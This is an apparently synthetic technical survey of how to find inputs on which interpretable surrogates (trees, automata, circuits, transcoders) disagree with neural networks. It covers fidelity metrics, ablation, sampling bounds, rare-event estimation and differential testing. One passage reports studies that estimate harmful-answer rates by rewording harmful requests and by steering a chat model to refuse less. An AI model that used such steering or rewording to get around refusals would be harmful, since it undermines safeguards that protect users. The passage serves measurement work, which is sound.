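# Searching for inputs on which an interpretable surrogate and the original network disagree

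## What is a surrogate, and what counts as a disagreement with the original network?

A trained neural network computes its outputs from thousands to billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what it will do on a new input by looking at them. Researchers often build a simpler model that people can read, called a surrogate, and study it in the network's place. A surrogate is useful only if it behaves like the original network, so its makers usually run both on a sample of inputs and report how closely the outputs match. How closely they match over a stated set of inputs is the surrogate's fidelity.

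A surrogate can match the original network well on average and still disagree with it on some inputs. Some researchers search for those inputs, much as a software tester searches for inputs that crash a program. They can use such an input, called a counterexample, to reject the surrogate or repair it.

In this section, f is the original network, g is the surrogate and x is an input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes building a surrogate as choosing, from some class of interpretable models, the g that minimizes L(g, f) + λR(g). Here L measures the mismatch between g and f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much weight complexity gets relative to mismatch. A surrogate built this way will usually disagree with the network on some inputs, because its maker has accepted some mismatch to get a simpler model.

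### Four kinds of surrogate

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a label. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents Trepan, a program that grows such a tree by querying a network for labels. In one task, a network predicted the party of members of the US Congress from 15 recorded votes. Trepan's trees for this task averaged about 11 questions and gave the same label as the network on 95.9% of test examples.

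A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and its final state determines whether it accepts the string. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used automata as surrogates for recurrent networks. These networks also process strings symbol by symbol, but they keep their state in a long vector of real numbers. One of the test languages contains every string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. An automaton with four states is enough for this language. Three states record whether the current run of 0s has length zero, one or two, and the fourth is a dead end for strings that have already broken the rule. The network for this language had two layers of 100 hidden units each, and the extraction recovered the correct automaton in under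 two seconds.

A circuit is a subset of the network's own components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In one of these models, they isolated a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer mark where the opening quote is and whether it is single or double. An attention head, which carries information between positions in the text, then copies the type of quote to the place where the string must close.

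The fourth kind replaces a single layer. Transformers contain sublayers called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position in the text separately and are hard to interpret. A transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it, approximates an MLP's output as a sparse sum of feature vectors. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is on the input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that activity and adds to the output. Replacing the MLP with the transcoder and leaving the rest of the network unchanged gives a surrogate g, whose final outputs one can compare with those of f.

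### Measuring the difference on one input

Whether f and g disagree on x depends on a discrepancy measure D and a tolerance. For labels, D is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For numerical outputs, D can be the distance between the two numbers, and f and g disagree when it exceeds a chosen tolerance. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) scored trees with numerical outputs by their mean squared difference from the original model. Their tree for a network that predicts cars' fuel economy scored 2.37, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.5 miles per gallon. The tree and the network would disagree on many test cars at a tolerance of one mile per gallon, but possibly on none at a tolerance of ten.

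A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual measure for such outputs is the KL divergence. If the network gives token t probability P(t) and the surrogate gives it Q(t), then

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Mary" and "John". The network gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the surrogate 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. With P and Q swapped it comes to 0.311, so the order matters. Studies of circuits commonly put the network first, which penalizes a surrogate most for giving a low probability to tokens that the network makes likely.

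| Network (Mary, John) | Surrogate (Mary, John) | KL divergence | Does the top token change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0 | no |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.226 | no |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 1.758 | yes |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | yes |

The second and fourth rows show that disagreement under one criterion doesn't imply disagreement under the other. A surrogate can shift a lot of probability without changing the top token, or change the top token while shifting almost none.

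The choice of D can reverse which of two surrogates ranks closer to the original. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared two replacements for MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. One was a transcoder, and the other was a pruned MLP, which kept only the original's most active neurons and was followed by a linear correction that they trained. The transcoder was clearly closer in squared error at the layer's own output, but the pruned MLP was closer in KL divergence at the network's final output. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce does not affect the model's behavior. The final output is the better place to measure disagreement for predicting behavior.

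### The average and the maximum

"Agreement" can refer to either the average discrepancy over a distribution P of inputs, E[D(f(x), g(x))] for x drawn from P, or the maximum discrepancy over an input domain X, the largest value of D(f(x), g(x)) for any x in X. People often quote the average as if it were the maximum. Craven and Shavlik's 95.9%, the fraction of test examples on which the tree and network match, is an estimate of the first kind. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) observe in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* that earlier work judged circuits mostly by such averages, and they argue for examining the worst cases as well.

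The average discrepancy can't exceed the maximum, so a small maximum guarantees a small average. But the maximum can be large even when the average is small. If the average over N equally likely inputs is a, the discrepancy could be N · a on one input and zero on all the others.

Average and maximum disagreement can differ greatly. For example, suppose x consists of 20 bits. The network f outputs the first bit, except when all 20 bits are 1, where it outputs 0. The surrogate g always outputs the first bit, so f and g differ on exactly one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Over uniformly random inputs, the average disagreement is about one in a million and fidelity is about 99.9999%, but the maximum disagreement is 1, the largest possible value.

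If we test g on 10,000 random inputs, the chance of including the one where it disagrees with f is 1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^10,000, or about 0.95%. About 99 in 100 such tests would therefore show perfect agreement, though a random sample with no disagreements still lets us bound how common they are. Someone who can read the rule for f needs only one try, because the word "unless" identifies the exception, so they set every bit to 1 and run both models. Real networks come without a written rule, but a search that uses partial knowledge of f or g still has a far better chance of finding a disagreement than random sampling does. The largest discrepancy found so far is always a lower bound on the maximum.

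Whether a disagreement on one input in a million matters depends on the input. If the twenty bits represent alarms in a power station, the exception is the input where every alarm is on.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the four kinds of surrogate into one scheme. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and, with the standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper's remedy for similar false findings in AI is to treat every explanation as a surrogate that answers queries about the network. Three choices then define the task: a distribution μ over queries, a class of admissible surrogates, and a discrepancy D. The simplest query asks for the output on input x. A more intrusive one asks what the output would be if somebody forced a given internal activation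 to a given value. The score of a surrogate e is its expected discrepancy,

L_μ(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) ], for q drawn from μ.

This is also an average. A search for counterexamples keeps the surrogate and the discrepancy measure but replaces the expectation with a maximum over the allowed queries. The paper also proves a result that applies here: when some surrogate in the class answers every query perfectly, adding queries can shrink the set of surrogates that do so but never enlarge it. A claim of agreement is therefore incomplete without the input domain. The strictest claim is that g(x) = f(x) for every x in that domain. Weaker guarantees, such as equality up to a tolerance, fall between that and a match on a finite test set.

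### Why a circuit needs an ablation

A tree or an automaton can run on its own, but a circuit's components get part of their input from components outside the circuit. Computing the circuit's output therefore requires substitutes for those missing values. Supplying them is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

Zero ablation sets the output of every removed component to zero. The method is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that suddenly zeroing a component can create conditions for later layers that did not occur in training, even when the component was irrelevant to the task. In its experiments, circuits under zero ablation needed more components to keep performing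 well.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Gao and colleagues did this to everything outside their quotation-mark circuit, using averages over the training data.

Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, the corrupted input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso describe the procedure for circuits defined by connections between components. The procedure runs the full network on the clean input x and on the corrupted input x̃, and records each component's output. It then runs the network on x again. For each connection from component A to component B outside the circuit, it subtracts A's clean contribution from B's input and adds A's contribution from the corrupted run. This works because transformer components add their outputs to a shared running total, so one component can send its clean output along some connections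 and its corrupted output along others.

The circuit's output depends on both inputs, so they write it C(x, x̃) and measure its disagreement with the full model M as D_KL(M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)). Each test point is therefore a pair of inputs. In one of their pairs, the clean input is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and in the corrupted input Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives away a drink. The circuit should still complete the first sentence as the full network does, whatever the removed components carry over from the second.

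A tiny network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why the choice of ablation matters. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a one-bit input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If the circuit is A alone and B is ablated to zero, the circuit matches the network on both possible inputs, so the maximum disagreement is 0. Resample ablation instead sets B to its value on a corrupted input, which gives four pairs of clean and corrupted inputs to test. When the clean input is 0 and the corrupted input is 1, B is 1, so the circuit outputs 1 while the network outputs 0. Zero ablation misses this disagreement because B is already 0 when the input is 0.

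The ablation is therefore part of the definition of g. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested a circuit in the small language model GPT-2 for sentences like Tiffany and Sean's. It found systematically lower scores under resample ablation than under mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when whole components were removed, not single connections. The score also changed with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

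Whether resample ablation is a stricter test than mean ablation depends on where the replacement values come from. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to satisfy than mean ablation when the values could come from anywhere in the training data, and much easier when they came from a closely matched prompt. In one of their tasks, the network must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, and the test cannot detect whether the circuit lacks the part that copies the name.

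### Disagreement without a correct answer

An ordinary adversarial example is an input, often one that somebody has altered slightly, on which a model gives a wrong answer, so you need to know the right answer to recognize one. Anyone can confirm a disagreement between the surrogate and the original network just by running both and comparing their outputs, whether the network's output is right, wrong or neither.

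Weiss and colleagues trained a recurrent network to recognize simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their search then found seven strings on which the network disagreed with the automaton proposed at that point. The network was right on four of them, including "@@y.net", which it rejected and the automaton accepted. It was wrong on the other three, including "25.net", which it accepted even though the string has no @ sign. The automaton correctly rejected "25.net", but the string still counts against it because a surrogate is supposed to match the network's answers, even the wrong ones.

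The same split can be calculated from Craven and Shavlik's percentages. On the voting data, the network was right 92.2% of the time and the tree 90.8%, and they differed on 4.1% of examples. There are only two parties to choose from, so exactly one of the models is right whenever they differ. The network was therefore right and the tree wrong on about 2.75% of all examples, and the reverse was true on about 1.35%. The surrogate was right in roughly a third of the disagreements.

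A high-fidelity surrogate does not necessarily predict the data well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A search for disagreements can use unlabeled prompts, because the KL divergence between the network's and the circuit's output distributions can be computed without knowing the correct answer. This is useful because much of what language models do has no correct answer. After "Sean gave a basketball to", for example, both "Tiffany" and "the" could sensibly come next, and there is no reference for how probable each should be.

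## What does agreement on random samples show?

Suppose a tester runs a surrogate and the original network on 10,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement. The two may still disagree somewhere, as in the twenty-bit example, but disagreements can't be common, or the test would almost certainly have found one. How common they can be depends on the number of samples and how sure the tester wants to be.

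### The limit after a clean test

Let p be the disagreement rate, the probability that f and g disagree on an input drawn at random from some chosen distribution. One draw shows agreement with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them show agreement with probability (1 − p)^n, which is never more than e^(−pn). When p is ln(1/δ)/n or higher, e^(−pn) is at most δ. After a clean test of n samples, the tester can therefore state that

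p < ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Getting the limit below 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples.

The 95% is a property of the test. If the true disagreement rate were above the limit, a test of this size would find no disagreements at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular surrogate's rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on how plausible a good surrogate was before the test.

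| Clean samples | Upper limit on the disagreement rate, 95% confidence | Disagreements this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many samples, but lowering the limit on the disagreement rate by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many. To have a 95% chance of hitting the exception in the twenty-bit example, a tester needs about 3.1 million random draws, three times the number of inputs that exist, because random draws repeat. Running every input once would take fewer runs and would show for certain whether the surrogate and the network ever disagree.

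### Repeated checks

The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the surrogate before drawing the samples and tested it once. People who repair surrogates instead find a disagreement, change the surrogate and test again, perhaps dozens of times. Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) shows how to learn a finite automaton in rounds like these. Her algorithm submits strings to an ideal teacher, which reports whether each one belongs to the language. From time to time it also submits a proposed automaton, in what is called an equivalence query, and the teacher either confirms that the automaton is correct on every string or returns a counterexample. Nobody can answer equivalence queries this reliably for a typical neural network, so testers have to use a random sample instead, treating any disagreement in it as the counterexample and the absence of disagreements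 as confirmation.

Each of these checks may pass a bad surrogate by luck. If twenty bad surrogates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be 64%. The remedy is to divide the total allowance for error, δ, among the checks, giving δ/2 to the first, δ/4 to the second and δ/2^i to the i-th. However many checks there are, these shares never add up to more than δ. Putting δ/2^i in place of δ in the formula for a clean test gives the number of samples for the i-th check,

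(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

where ε is the highest disagreement rate the tester is willing to accept. Every further check needs (ln 2)/ε more samples than the one before. With ε at 0.1% and δ at 5%, the first check takes about 3,700 samples, the tenth 9,900 and the hundredth 72,300.

The tester will draw fewer samples than this in practice, because a check can stop at its first counterexample and only the one that ends in a "yes" has to run to full length. Instead of halving the share of δ at each check, the tester can also give the ith check a share of δ/(i(i + 1)). These shares also add up to no more than δ, and the hundredth check then takes about 12,200 samples. The tester still has to draw new inputs for every check, because a repaired surrogate will agree with the network on the inputs used to repair it, and that agreement is no evidence about other inputs.

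### Bounding a high percentile

A clean test requires a tolerance, so that every input counts as either agreement or disagreement. Researchers usually score circuits by KL divergence, so for circuits it's often more natural to bound the 99th percentile, which is the largest divergence on all but the worst 1% of inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula for how many samples this takes (their Proposition 2.1).

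The tester draws n pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, computes the divergence for each pair and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The value 99% of the way up the list is a natural estimate, but it comes out below the true 99th percentile about half the time. So the tester reads off a value slightly further up, at position (p + ε)n, rounded up to a whole number. Here p is 0.99 and ε is a safety margin. This value is too low only if at least that many samples fell below the true percentile. Each sample falls below it with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that the bound holds is

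F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials. The shape of the distribution of divergences doesn't enter into it, which is useful because nobody knows that shape in advance.

With a margin of 0.005, 1,049 samples are enough for 95% confidence. The tester takes the 1,044th smallest value, which is the sixth largest. On average, about 10.5 of the 1,049 samples lie above the true 99th percentile. The sixth largest value falls below that percentile only when five or fewer samples lie above it, which happens about 5% of the time.

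Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compare this exact count with two standard inequalities that give simpler formulas.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin | Exact | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | 122 | 937 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 2,659 | 14,979 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 2,978 | 92,104 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 44,987 | 13,815,511 |

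Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a confidence of at least 1 − exp(−2nε²). This expression doesn't depend on the percentile p, so the guarantee must also hold for the median, where the count of samples below the percentile varies most. At the 99th percentile, the variance of that count is about 25 times smaller, and Hoeffding's formula gives a sample size 57 times larger than the tester needs. Someone who used it to plan a test might give up on a bound that takes only a thousand runs.

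The row with 59 samples is again a clean test, because at that size the rule picks the largest of the 59 values. That value is too low only if all 59 samples fall below the 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

### A million pairs from two thousand inputs

For their main results, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted inputs for each circuit and ran every combination, a million pairs in all. These pairs aren't independent, because each clean input appears in a thousand of them. If a circuit handles one clean sentence badly whatever the corrupted sentence is, that sentence produces a thousand bad pairs. The sample therefore doesn't give the very tight bound on the 99.99th percentile that a million independent pairs would.

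The opposite error, missing a failure, is more worrying. Suppose the circuit fails on a kind of clean sentence that makes up one in 5,000 sentences in the distribution. A million independent pairs would include about 200 such sentences. But if the million pairs are built from only 1,000 clean inputs, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains such a sentence.

The million pairs combine 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, so they are not independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point this out and suggest counting them as 1,000 independent samples. This is cautious, and it is justified because matching the first clean input with the first corrupted one, the second with the second, and so on gives 1,000 independent pairs. With 1,000 samples, the confidence is 92% for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01, and 93% for the 99th with a margin of 0.005. In a separate run,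 they drew a million pairs independently, matching each corrupted input more closely to its clean one. For that run, a margin of 0.0005 gives 98.9% confidence for the 95th percentile and practically 100% for the 99th and above. The extra combinations in the main run help to find bad pairs, since each clean input is paired with 1,000 corrupted ones, but they don't count as extra samples in the formula.

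### What these bounds leave open

No number of random samples gives an upper bound on the maximum divergence between f and g unless we know something else about them. A bound on the 99th percentile doesn't limit how large the top 1% can be. For the circuit that completes sentences like Tiffany and Sean's, the largest divergence that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found was more than 1.5 times the 99th percentile, and inputs they didn't sample may give larger ones.

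The bounds also hold only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If no input is more than M times as likely under another distribution as in the test, the disagreement rate there can be at most M times as high. With M = 100, a test that finds no disagreements on 10,000 inputs still allows a rate of 3%. If the surrogate will be used on inputs that the test could never have produced, there is no such M. For example, the sentences in the test above mention only eight possible objects, among them a ring, a bone and a computer, so even a billion samples would not show whether the surrogate and the network agree on sentences about a ninth.

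Small changes to the inputs can greatly change how often a model behaves in a particular way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, with rewordings not meant to trick the models, and estimated how often various chat models would comply. Rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude; for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it ranged from about one in a million to 19%. The study measured harmful answers, but there is no obvious reason why disagreement rates should be steadier.

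Finally, an adversary needs only one input on which the surrogate fails, and can use it every time. An upper bound on the disagreement rate for random inputs does not protect against this.

### Rates too small to sample directly

When disagreements are rare, plain sampling is inefficient because almost every run shows agreement. Statisticians have methods that concentrate on rare cases, and since 2024 several groups have adapted them to language models. These groups estimated how often one model produces some rare output, not how often a network and a surrogate disagree. In principle the methods also apply to disagreements, since they need only an event that can be checked on each run, such as the KL divergence exceeding 1.

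Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, chosen to make the event more common than it is under the original distribution P, and corrects for the change by counting each input that shows the event as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. In the twenty-bit example, if Q sets each bit to 1 with probability 0.9, the all-ones input turns up in 12% of draws and counts as 7.8 millionths each time. The average comes to about one in a million, which is the true rate, and an estimate from a thousand draws is usually within 10% of it. But if Q favors zeros instead, the all-ones input practically never appears, so the tester almost always gets an estimate of zero, even though the estimator is correct on average under either choice of Q.

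Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a benchmark for such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a given token as their top output on random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, kept tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would almost always estimate the rate as zero.

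Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One changes the token probabilities at each position separately, favoring tokens that raise the target's score according to the gradient. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, with steps adapted from a known attack on chat models. The walk did better on the larger models, probably because the effect of one token depends more on the other tokens in those models. Both methods search for examples of the rare event and weight them to correct for how they were sampled. Wu and Hilton note that any search method can become an estimator if these weights can be computed.

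Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't have to find an input that causes the event. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the network's last internal activation into two parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that n real runs yield n² artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because the probability of an event can be easy to estimate even when an example can't feasibly be found. For instance, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search will find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives the right probability.

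Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. To estimate how often all twenty bits are 1, a tester can first estimate how often the first five are (1 in 32). The tester then keeps the inputs that passed, copies them, redraws their other bits and checks the next five. After four rounds the estimate is (1/32)^4, or one in 1,048,576, and reaching it takes a few thousand runs. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to the event. In this example I chose the levels knowing where the exception was. The labels of f and g couldn't have guided the search, because they match until the last bit flips. A KL divergence can rise gradually, so it's a better candidate.

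Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran multilevel splitting on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They scored samples by the target token's margin over all others, and moved through the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from token to token. Splitting performed best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model under one measure. Quadratic logit decomposition performed best when underestimates counted much more.

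Wu and Hilton had ranked importance sampling first on the same benchmark, probably in part because they adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. This adjustment turns zeros into small positive numbers, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't make it. For a claim of fidelity, underestimating the rate is more dangerous than overestimating it, so a method that errs high may be the better choice. Another drawback of splitting on activations is that it can estimate the rate without finding an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree, and repairing the surrogate requires such an input.

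On larger models the gains have been smaller. Angell and colleagues fixed the request and estimated how often a chat model would give a harmful answer to it. For Q they used the same model with an added internal signal that makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around one in 10,000. They checked against 10,000 plain samples per request, so they could not directly confirm their much smaller estimates, some of which were below one in a billion. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 10,000 plain samples included at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

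Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a second model. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished answers that look promising and drop some of the others. They adjust the weight of each remaining answer so that the estimate stays correct on average. For toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model, at a rate near one in 100,000, their best setting was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. When they judged promise only by how toxic the text already was, the method was less than half as efficient. Their reference rate came from about a million plain samples, or about 13 toxic stories at that rate, so it could easily be off by a quarter.

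Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated the probabilities of rarer outputs on a smaller model, with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They looked for stories that were unusually hard to read by repeatedly cutting a story off at some point and regenerating the rest. They biased this process toward difficult text and corrected for the bias afterwards. With the same number of generated tokens as about 4 million plain samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Some of the estimates for the rarest stories changed by nearly their own size when the team doubled the length of the runs, so those are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

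Rates can sometimes be estimated without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate from the weights how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, they estimated rates a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error under 30%. However, their networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, and they expect trained networks to require new methods.

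Another option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a bad answer for each of several hundred requests. They took the ten highest probabilities and transformed them so that, according to extreme value theory, they should lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They report useful forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude.

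A tester could make the same kind of forecast from the ten largest KL divergences in a sample. The forecast assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution and that the worst of them are more extreme versions of the worst inputs seen so far. In the twenty-bit example, all ten thousand discrepancies in a typical sample are exactly zero, so the line fitted to them stays at zero.

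## How are disagreeing inputs found by search?

Random sampling doesn't learn from its results: after ten thousand draws, the next is no more likely to show a disagreement than the first. A search uses what it has seen to choose the next input. Its task is to

maximize D(f(x), g(x)) over x in X,

where X is the input domain. Most methods take an input, change it, run both models on the result and keep the change if the discrepancy went up. How they choose the change depends on whether the models have gradients and whether the inputs are continuous, like pixels, or discrete, like words.

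Rerunning both models can confirm a disagreement, but a failed search is harder to interpret. The search may have stopped at an input where every small change lowers the discrepancy, even though a much larger one exists elsewhere.

### Gradient ascent on two networks

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights with the input fixed. If f and g are both differentiable, a search can repeatedly compute the gradient of their discrepancy with respect to x and move x a small step in the direction that increases the discrepancy.

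*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) used this method to make images that two classifiers label differently. The aim was to find out which classifiers see most like people. Neither network was therefore a surrogate for the other, but the search would be the same if one were.

The search first fixes two labels, for example 7 and 3, and looks for an image that f takes for a 7 and g for a 3. It scores an image by

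c(x) = min{ p_f(7), 1 − p_f(3), p_g(3), 1 − p_g(7) },

where p_f(7) is the probability f gives to the image containing a 7. The terms with a minus sign are there because these classifiers rate each digit separately, and could report both a 7 and a 3 in the same image.

Taking the minimum prevents an input from scoring well when it meets the conditions for only one of the models. Suppose f classifies an input as a 7 with full confidence and g detects no digit. The four terms are then 1, 1, 0 and 1. Their minimum is 0, whereas their average of 0.75 would make the input look like a success.

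The search starts from random noise and adjusts it to raise the score until the score stops improving. The exact minimum depends only on the lowest of its four terms, so Golan and colleagues first optimized a smooth version in which all four terms count, then sharpened it in two stages until the lowest term dominated. If the final score was below 0.85, they started again from new noise, up to five attempts in all. They accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

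One of their digit classifiers had no gradient formula, so in that experiment they estimated gradients by making each pixel brighter, then darker, and rerunning the models each time. With 784 pixels, this takes 1,568 runs of each model per gradient. They began with very large brightness changes and gradually reduced them. The search got stuck less often with these estimates than with exact gradients, even on the classifiers that had them, perhaps because small bumps in the score have less effect on estimates made with large changes. With color photographs, searches using exact gradients rarely got stuck.

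The nine digit classifiers form 36 pairs, and the search found images on which the two classifiers in each pair disagree, although not for every combination of digits. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. A model that learns what images of each digit look like predicted their ratings best. On the ordinary images alone, however, classifiers trained only to tell digits apart predicted the ratings better than that model. A second experiment, with seven classifiers of color photographs, also favored a model that had partly learned what the images look like.

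When the search compared two ordinary digit classifiers, the images it found often looked meaningless to people. Whether such an image should count against a surrogate depends on the input domain.

### Choosing what to climb

KL divergence changes smoothly, so a search can maximize it directly by gradient ascent. A measure that records only whether two labels differ is flat except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so its gradient can't guide the search. The search must then use a smooth substitute, and a poorly chosen one can lead it away from disagreements.

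Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, study this problem in a different kind of search, one that keeps the inputs fixed and trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with a given classifier on familiar data and disagree with it on new data. (The "surrogates" in their title are substitute losses, not models.) They prove that, with more than two labels, two common losses for disagreement can reach their best possible value while the critic disagrees less than it could.

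One of these losses averages −ln p_c over every label c except y, the label the critic should avoid. It is lowest when the other labels share the probability evenly, but disagreement only requires one of them to be more probable than y. Suppose there are ten labels and disagreeing on some input counts twice as much as agreeing, so the critic should disagree. The combined loss is lowest when y gets a third of the probability and each other label gets about 7%, which means the critic still chooses y.

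Marchant and colleagues propose −ln(1 − p_y) instead, which lowers p_y without fixing how the remaining probability is split among the other labels. This loss produced the most disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and data shift. They also give a proof that optimizing it maximizes disagreement for any number of labels. The ten-label example appears to contradict this, because the new loss is also lowest there when p_y is one third, and if the other labels split the rest evenly, y is still the most probable label. With two labels the problem doesn't arise, and all three losses are equivalent.

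Their theorem doesn't directly cover a search over inputs, where both models are fixed and only x changes. But a substitute loss can mislead that search too. Suppose f labels two candidate images "cat" and g gives them these probabilities:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g's probability for "cat" | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| g's probability for "dog" | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| g's probability for each of eight other labels | 0.08 | 0.01 |
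| Does g disagree with f? | no | yes |
| Average of −ln p_c over the other labels (lower should mean more disagreement) | 2.53 | 4.17 |
| −ln(1 − p_cat) (lower should mean more disagreement) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| ln(p_best other / p_cat) (higher should mean more disagreement) | −1.25 | 0.17 |

Both losses favor image 1, on which the models agree. The last row is g's score for its best label other than "cat", minus its score for "cat". This margin is positive exactly when g's top label differs from f's, so it is a safer objective to maximize. Fixing a pair of labels in advance, as the search for controversial images does, also avoids the problem, but it requires one search per pair.

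A poor loss can make the search fail more often, and the tester may then mistake the failure for agreement. It can't produce a false counterexample, because the tester still checks the actual labels.

### Differential testing

Software testers often run several programs that should do the same job on the same inputs and investigate any difference. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, brought this practice, called differential testing, to neural networks. Their search starts from a real input, the seed, to which all the networks give the same label c. With two networks, it climbs

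p_f(c) − λ₁ · p_g(c) + λ₂ · n(x).

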